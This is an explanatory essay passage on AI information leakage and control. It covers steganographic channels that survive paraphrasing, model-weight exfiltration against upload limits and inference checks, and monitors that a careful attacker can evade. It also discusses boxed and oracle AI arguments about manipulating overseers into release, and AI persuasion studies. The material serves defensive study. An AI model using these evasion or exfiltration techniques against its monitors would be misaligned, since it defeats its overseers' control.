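Even perfect rephrasing can't remove every hidden message, because it has to preserve the meaning. If the assistant encodes a signal in its choice of which true facts to mention, a faithful rewrite will mention the same facts and so preserve the signal. Hopper and colleagues also prove that hidden messages can survive a warden who alters the text, if the changes are limited. A more drastic rewrite would destroy more of the hidden message, but it would also lose more of the report's content.

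The budgets have a similar weakness. As Metere describes it, the software deducts from a budget when it finds signs such as blocks of encoded data or text that resists compression, so a message hidden in ordinary-looking sentences would presumably use very little of the budget. To guarantee a limit, the office would have to deduct the most that each message could carry, which is 12.5 bits for the staffing form but hundreds or thousands for a page of free text. It would also need a budget for the whole group of recipients, since ten colleagues who receive different messages can combine them.

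Metere concedes that no filter can reduce the leak to zero, because an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The office could have ordinary code send "no report this week" whenever the assistant produces nothing, but readers could still tell this from a real report. The office can instead count silence as another possible output. An assistant that may answer yes, answer no or stay silent has three outputs, so its limit is about 1.6 bits instead of 1.

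### Limits that protect model weights

Limits on output work best for large secrets, such as an AI company's model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over its network, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, however thoroughly they broke in.

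Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) makes an early, detailed case for capping how much data can leave a data centre. It argues that a company's best model may generate roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters (individual weights). A model with a trillion one-byte parameters has 8 trillion bits of weights. A trillion uncompressed tokens, at 16.6 bits each, take up about 17 trillion bits, so a limit that allowed them through would leave enough room to send out the weights. Compressed to 1.5 bits each, the same tokens take up less than a fifth as much space as the weights. The company could therefore compress the text inside the data centre, decompress it outside using a weaker model that it doesn't mind losing, and set the limit too low for the weights ever to fit.

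In the post, Ryan Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance of cheaply stopping anyone who couldn't physically enter the building, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He was most uncertain about how many tokens a model would generate. *Verifying LLM Inference* uses a much less favourable example, a model with one terabyte of weights in a data centre that sends out about a terabyte a day. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, a year of that traffic would be more than 36 times the size of the weights.

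A limit can still slow a thief down and make the theft easier to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. It said that it could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft, and that it expected to lower the limits over time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, but thieves can compress the weights so that they take less time to send.

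Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues try to reduce the share of a model's traffic that an attacker can use to steal its weights. Their attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its replies. A model normally chooses each token partly at random. If the company fixes the random numbers in advance, a trusted machine can rerun the same prompt and check whether the server sent the right tokens. This removes most of the variety that hidden messages need, but some remains because tiny numerical differences between machines occasionally change a token even without interference. In tests on the model Qwen3-30B, the check left the attacker able to use less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic. In the one-terabyte example, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

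The check establishes only that the server ran the model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it does not catch a model that reveals a secret as part of its intended behaviour. If a contractor's email caused the salary assistant to signal a salary through the wording of its report, the trusted machine would produce the same report from the same email, and the check would pass.

A patient attacker may also change so few tokens that no single reply looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence from many replies. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and after each reply multiplies it by

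1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier replies. If the server is honest and q is not too low, this factor averages at most 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, so the monitor raises the alarm at 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the risk that q is too low brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a suspicious mismatch.

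Against attackers who didn't know the random numbers, the monitor raised the alarm in every simulated run, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who did know them could restrict their changes to places where honest machines often disagree. On one version of Qwen3-30B, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token and never set off the alarm in 250 replies. At that model's average reply length, 250 replies come to about 70,000 tokens, which would carry around 2,100 bits, or eight encryption keys.

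At the same rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a salary figure encoded in 20 bits would take about 660 tokens, or a little over one page of a report.

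## Why a small leak or a single answer can still do harm

Limiting how many bits an agent can leak does not limit how much harm those bits can do. If an office could hold its salary assistant to leaking one bit a week, a salary encoded in 20 bits would take 20 weeks to leak. A yes-or-no answer to "Does the company plan to cut jobs?" would take one week and might do far more damage.

The limit of log₂ N bits depends only on N, the number of outputs an agent can produce. To bound the harm, somebody has to look at what each output leads to. Let h(a) be the harm that follows from output a. The worst case is then

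max h(a), taken over every output a that the agent can produce.

The number of bits in an answer doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A yes-or-no answer to "Should we open the dam?" carries at most one bit, but acting on it could flood a valley. A choice among a million background patterns for a slide can carry about 20 bits and is harmless unless somebody reads a message into the pattern.

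### How one bit can be enough

Lampson proposed limiting the capacity of channels that nobody could close. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit may not protect the customer if the program and its owner can both reason about what to send. He calls this the strategic confinement problem.

Take a clinic whose agent reads patients' records and sends bills to an insurer. The insurer may see the bills but not the diagnoses. The clinic has fixed everything about the bill except a choice between two equally correct wordings, so each bill carries at most one bit. Applied to this clinic, the argument has four steps:

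1. Some capacity remains. In Schroeder de Witt's version, the customer can neither rewrite nor certify the billing software and can only check that a bill looks plausible. Here, the agent still chooses the wording.
2. Some short fact in the data is very damaging. A medical record may fill hundreds of pages, but whether the patient has a particular disease is a yes or a no.
3. The agent and the insurer both recognise that this is the fact that matters, without ever discussing it. Economists call such a meeting point a Schelling point: an option that people choose independently because it stands out to all of them.
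4. They therefore don't need to use the channel to agree on a subject. The bill only has to carry the answer, and one bit is enough.

The clinic's guarantee of one bit per bill is still correct, but it doesn't protect the patient. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the agents are only compressing the record, which confinement theory has always allowed for, but says the danger lies in what they keep, since they can choose it for the damage it does.

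Leaking a diagnosis may take even less than one bit. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, the insurer can already be fairly sure that any given patient doesn't, and by the entropy formula the diagnosis contains only about 0.08 bits on average. A limit of one bit per bill is then about twelve times too high.

### When a limit on bits does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would let the clinic infer bounded harm from a bounded leak:

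- The sender is not strategic, so it won't seek out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver lack the common ground to settle on a damaging fact together.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

Ordinary capacity limits often meet the last condition when the harm depends on a large amount of data, as with stolen model weights. The condition is much harder to meet for a diagnosis, and as stated it isn't quite enough to prevent harm. Suppose half of a specialist clinic's patients have the disease, so the diagnosis contains a full bit, and noise makes the insurer misread one bill in four. The channel's capacity is only 0.19 bits, well below the entropy, yet the insurer now guesses right 75% of the time instead of 50%. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the damaging fact,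 which is the safer requirement.

The condition about strategic senders has a different weakness. Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than an arbitrary fragment of the record. But the owner of Lampson's service might have written it to leak and picked the credit score in advance. An agent that merely follows instructions is no safer, because whoever writes a prompt injection can pick the fact for it. So the condition has to cover everyone who can shape what the sender does, and under that reading the inference was already unsafe in 1973. An agent that can reason adds a further risk because it can read the record and find the damaging fact itself, so nobody has to know beforehand what the record contains.

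### Whether anyone has to be listening

Strategic confinement assumes a receiver who understands the signal. Besides agreeing on the subject, the insurer has to know that the bill's wording means something and which wording means "ill". If it considers both readings equally likely, it learns nothing from the bill, even if the diagnosis obviously matters.

Repeated contact makes this easier, because an insurer that already knows a few patients' diagnoses can compare them with the bills. Two copies of the same model might also start with a lot in common. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and preliminary work suggesting that independent agents' success depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. These findings make the premise plausible for two agents that deal with each other every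 week, but they are weak evidence about an assistant built in good faith and a stranger who reads one of its reports.

Some leaks don't need a cooperative sender. A considerate agent might add "we wish you strength" only to letters to seriously ill patients, and anyone who saw a few of those letters could work out the rule. This unplanned leak is an ordinary implicit flow, and it reveals exactly the kind of fact that Schroeder de Witt worries about.

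Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents become more useful, because planning, using tools and modelling other minds all help agents coordinate. He argues that more capable monitors won't cancel this out, because they mostly get better at finding and narrowing channels, which doesn't help much if a single bit does the damage. That seems right for monitors that read messages. A monitor could instead look at consequences, for instance by checking whether the insurer refuses unusually many patients with one disease. This would come too late for the first patients refused, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that it could work only if the pattern shows up in time to prevent the harm.

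### Weighing a leak by its value to an adversary

Researchers who measure leaks already knew that bits and damage can come apart. In 2012 Alvim and colleagues proposed valuing a leak by what an adversary can do with it. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) sets out the method. The adversary picks an action w, the secret is x, and a gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit. Before seeing any output, the adversary's best expected gain is

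V = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x),

where the sum covers every possible secret. After seeing the output, the adversary can pick a different action for each output, and the average gain rises to V′. The leak is the ratio V′ / V or the difference V′ − V.

Smith's measure is the special case in which the adversary gains 1 for guessing the whole secret and 0 otherwise. Other gain functions describe other aims. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) includes an adversary who gets several guesses, and *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) includes one who only wants to know whether Alice's data is in a data set.

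If gains are never negative, the counting argument for guesses also applies here, so one bit can at most double the adversary's best expected gain. A limit on bits therefore bounds harm in one sense, but a single doubling may be enough to cause the full harm, since it can raise the adversary's chance of success from one half to certainty.

The limit also fails if the adversary can lose by acting wrongly, a case that *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) covers by allowing negative gains. Suppose an insurer saves 50,000 by refusing a customer who has the disease and loses 1,000 in profit by refusing one who doesn't. If one customer in a hundred is ill, refusing everyone would lose an average of 490 per customer, so the insurer refuses nobody and gains nothing. If each bill reveals the diagnosis, the insurer can refuse only the ill and gain an average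 of 500 per customer. No multiple of V can describe this increase, because the gain starts at zero. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm is spread, since 99 customers in a hundred notice nothing and one loses a policy worth 50,000.

This framework covers much of the strategic confinement argument, as Schroeder de Witt partly concedes. He replies that somebody has to write down the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents can choose their target after seeing the data. That difference matters less than it seems, because *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* covers an adversary who wants to guess any function of the secret, so an analyst can take the worst case without knowing which function the agents will pick. The mathematics still doesn't show how bad it would be for an insurer to know a diagnosis, so somebody has to find out what insurers do with diagnoses. Schroeder de Witt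 presents his note as a reinterpretation of confinement and says it offers no new theory of communication. It holds up well as a warning against treating capacity limits as safety limits.

### Readers who simply believe the answer

An agent can also do harm without leaking anything, because people believe it. If the manager asks whether to renew a contractor's contract, the assistant's "yes" is only one bit, but the manager may act on it. A wrong answer gives away no secret, so a check on who may read the output will let it through, and it will use very little of a budget of bits. If the manager forwards the recommendation, colleagues receive it with the manager's authority behind it. If the answer is a spreadsheet formula or a script, somebody may run it with permissions the assistant never had.

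People act on advice from AI assistants. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. Following advice without learning much from it is often sensible, but it may leave people with little basis for noticing a bad answer.

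### Arguments about boxed AI

Philosophers and AI safety researchers studied this problem before language models became useful, usually by imagining a superintelligence that people keep in a sealed computer and consult. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" version, in which the AI is confined to a simulated world and nothing gets out. He concluded that such a system is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful or interesting, it must affect us somehow, and at a minimum we have to observe it, which already lets information out of the simulation.

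So far the argument resembles the proof that a useful report violates noninterference, and it is just as hard to dispute. Chalmers goes further and argues that a system much more intelligent than people could work out what to say to make them release it, for example by describing the diseases it could cure. If it had access to human texts, it could even do this without talking to them, by modeling its observers and behaving in ways that led them to let it out. He therefore wanted to stop information about people from leaking in as well.

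This further step is a claim about psychology, and it doesn't follow from the first. An output can affect its readers, as a thermometer's reading does, without its author being able to produce any effect it likes. How far a clever author can steer readers depends on what they can check, what else they know, and what they can do. Chalmers himself thought confinement might work for a while with early systems and would be safer than giving them bodies. But today's language models fail his condition on incoming information from the start, because they learn from human texts.

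In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) answered Chalmers with a protocol that he hoped might delay the harm while people still benefited from the system. Its main idea is a "safe question", which people could answer themselves given time and whose possible answers seem equally likely to them. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. The answer is one bit, and the scientist would have had to choose one to try first anyway.

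Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. An honest AI's advice wastes none of the scientist's time, a hostile AI's advice wastes three years, and a coin toss wastes a year and a half on average. If p is the chance that the AI is honest, following its advice wastes an average of 3(1 − p) years, which beats the coin toss only if p is more than one half. Asking the question therefore carries some risk, but the loss can't exceed three years, whatever the AI's motives. That limit comes from the question the scientist chose. "Shall we release you?" also has a one-bit answer, but acting on it could do far more harm.

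Questions like this are hard to find. The experts who approve them must be confident that both answers are acceptable, and a hostile system might know of a side effect that they don't. People would also be tempted to relax the rules after a run of good answers. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a protocol that plans for this. It begins with the tightest limits on input and output. After a level has proved safe for some time, the operators reset the system and loosen the limits. A hostile system could behave well until the limits were loose enough to exploit, although the resets would make this harder. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy considered confinement unlikely to succeed with powerful AI.

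Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned in 2012 that an oracle AI, which can only answer questions, could still bribe, blackmail or manipulate the people it talks to, pretend to be benevolent, or shape its answers to change the world in ways that lead to its release. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists precautions from this literature, including limiting answers to yes or no and resetting the oracle after each question so that it can't build up influence over many conversations.

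The chapter *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* concludes that a hostile oracle might in principle manipulate people through yes-or-no answers, even with resets. Whether it could do so in practice is unclear and depends on how well it could hide that its answers were dishonest.

Another proposal aims to remove the motive to influence readers. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) mentions "counterfactual oracles", which earn a reward only when no human ever sees the answer. For example, if nobody reads a forecast for tomorrow, software can later score it against what happened. An oracle whose only goal was its score would gain nothing by influencing readers. This works only if software can score the answer without a human reading it and the reward really determines the system's goal.

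### How persuasive an AI can be

These arguments depended on guesses about how well a machine could persuade people. By 2026 researchers had measured this, at least for politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

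The human opponents included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They then reached 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points behind the AI.

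The researchers also tested the AI with limits on its length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Held to a similar length and speed, the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. The limit removed its lead, but it remained as persuasive as the best people in the study, and a 55-word reply can still carry far more information than the staffing form's 12.5 bits.

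Much of the AI's advantage probably came from the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limit. The claims didn't have to be true, since the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that speaker had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

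Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, which amounts to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

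The two studies are consistent. An AI can be very persuasive when someone listens to its case, but people choose most of their conversations, and a chatbot can't make them discuss economic policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less so about an office assistant, because the manager has asked for its report and intends to read it.

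### Readers who are checking the work

None of these experiments put a reader in the manager's position. The participants had no salary file to compare with what they read, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. Most of the questions had no correct answer, and at most £1 was at stake in the donation. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could persuade the people who audit it, but they didn't test it.

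The result on inaccurate claims is the most worrying one for a checker, but it may not apply outside the experiments. Someone who receives 300 words at a time in a live chat has little chance to look anything up, while a manager with the payroll figures and a free afternoon can check the claims. But a manager who has read fifty correct reports in a row may check the next one less carefully than the strangers in the experiments would.

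In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise with an AI, though some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. A manager might similarly stop objecting to the assistant's conclusions, which could make matters worse. But a manager who doesn't want to argue can still check those conclusions, for example by comparing two numbers.

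The chess proposal comes closer to what an office needs to know. A player receives advice from an oracle without knowing whether it wants the player to win or to lose. Hostile oracles are common enough that always following the advice is worse than always ignoring it. The study would test whether a player who can examine each suggested move does better than one who ignores them all, and how this changes with the length of the messages and the gap in skill. Because chess has a definite result, the study could measure how much harm a checker prevents, which a study of opinions can't.

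Some evidence suggests that how a model is set up matters as much as how alert its readers are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers told the AI to promote the theory and allowed it to lie, it raised belief substantially. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, and a later correction reversed it. An office can also tell its model to use only accurate information, but the model may not follow the instruction.

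### Limiting the damage directly

Schroeder de Witt thinks designers should ask which outcomes the remaining communication allows, and how bad they could be. In the worst-case formula, designers can leave N large and remove the outputs or consequences for which h(a) is high.

One safeguard is to let through only answers that a machine can check. If the assistant draws up a shift rota, for example, ordinary code can confirm that every shift has enough people and that nobody works more than five days, which is much easier than producing the rota. A mathematical proof is the extreme case. Even if it is thousands of lines long and comes from an author nobody trusts, a proof checker such as Lean will reject it if a step fails.

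The check limits harm only as far as it covers what the reader cares about. The assistant could always choose a passing rota that gives a particular employee the weekends, and it could still hide a message in the order of the names. Similarly, a correct proof can prove a slightly different statement from the one its reader wanted. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that even an oracle for a narrow subject is dangerous if its answers are hard to verify, because it could pursue a plan without the user noticing. Most of a staffing report is hard to verify, because code can confirm figures such as the average salary but not claims such as a team being "under pressure".

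When nobody can check an answer in advance, the office can delay acting on it or make sure it can undo the action. If the assistant may pay out at most 2,000 a day and somebody reconciles the accounts every seven days, a week of bad payments costs at most 14,000, however persuasive the invoices were. If the bank can recall payments within the week, the final loss may be close to zero. The limit depends on somebody noticing the bad payments, so a two-day hold during which nobody reviews the payment only delays the harm by two days.

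Delay might also help protect against persuasion, since the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had faded considerably when they measured them again months later. But those results don't show whether an office would benefit from waiting overnight. A second opinion from somebody who hasn't read the assistant's argument would probably help more than the delay alone.

The clinic can correct a wrong bill, but it can't make the insurer forget a leaked diagnosis. It may be possible, though, to restrict what the reader can do with the answer. If an enforced law forbids the insurer to refuse customers because of their health, learning the diagnosis no longer gains the insurer 500 per customer, because its best lawful action is the same with or without the bit. The leak is as large as before and the patient still loses some privacy, but keeps the insurance.

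Within the office, software can impose similar restrictions. The assistant's opinion of a contractor could determine which contract the manager reviews first, but not whether a contract is renewed or ended. A wrong answer then wastes some of the manager's time. A script the assistant writes could run on a copy of the accounts, and somebody could compare the copy with the original before anything changes. With these restrictions, the assistant saves less labour, especially on decisions where a mistake would be worst. The restrictions also bind only readers who are subject to the office's rules. A colleague who learns from the report that the new engineer earns more can still resign, even though they can't use the payroll system to act on what they learned.
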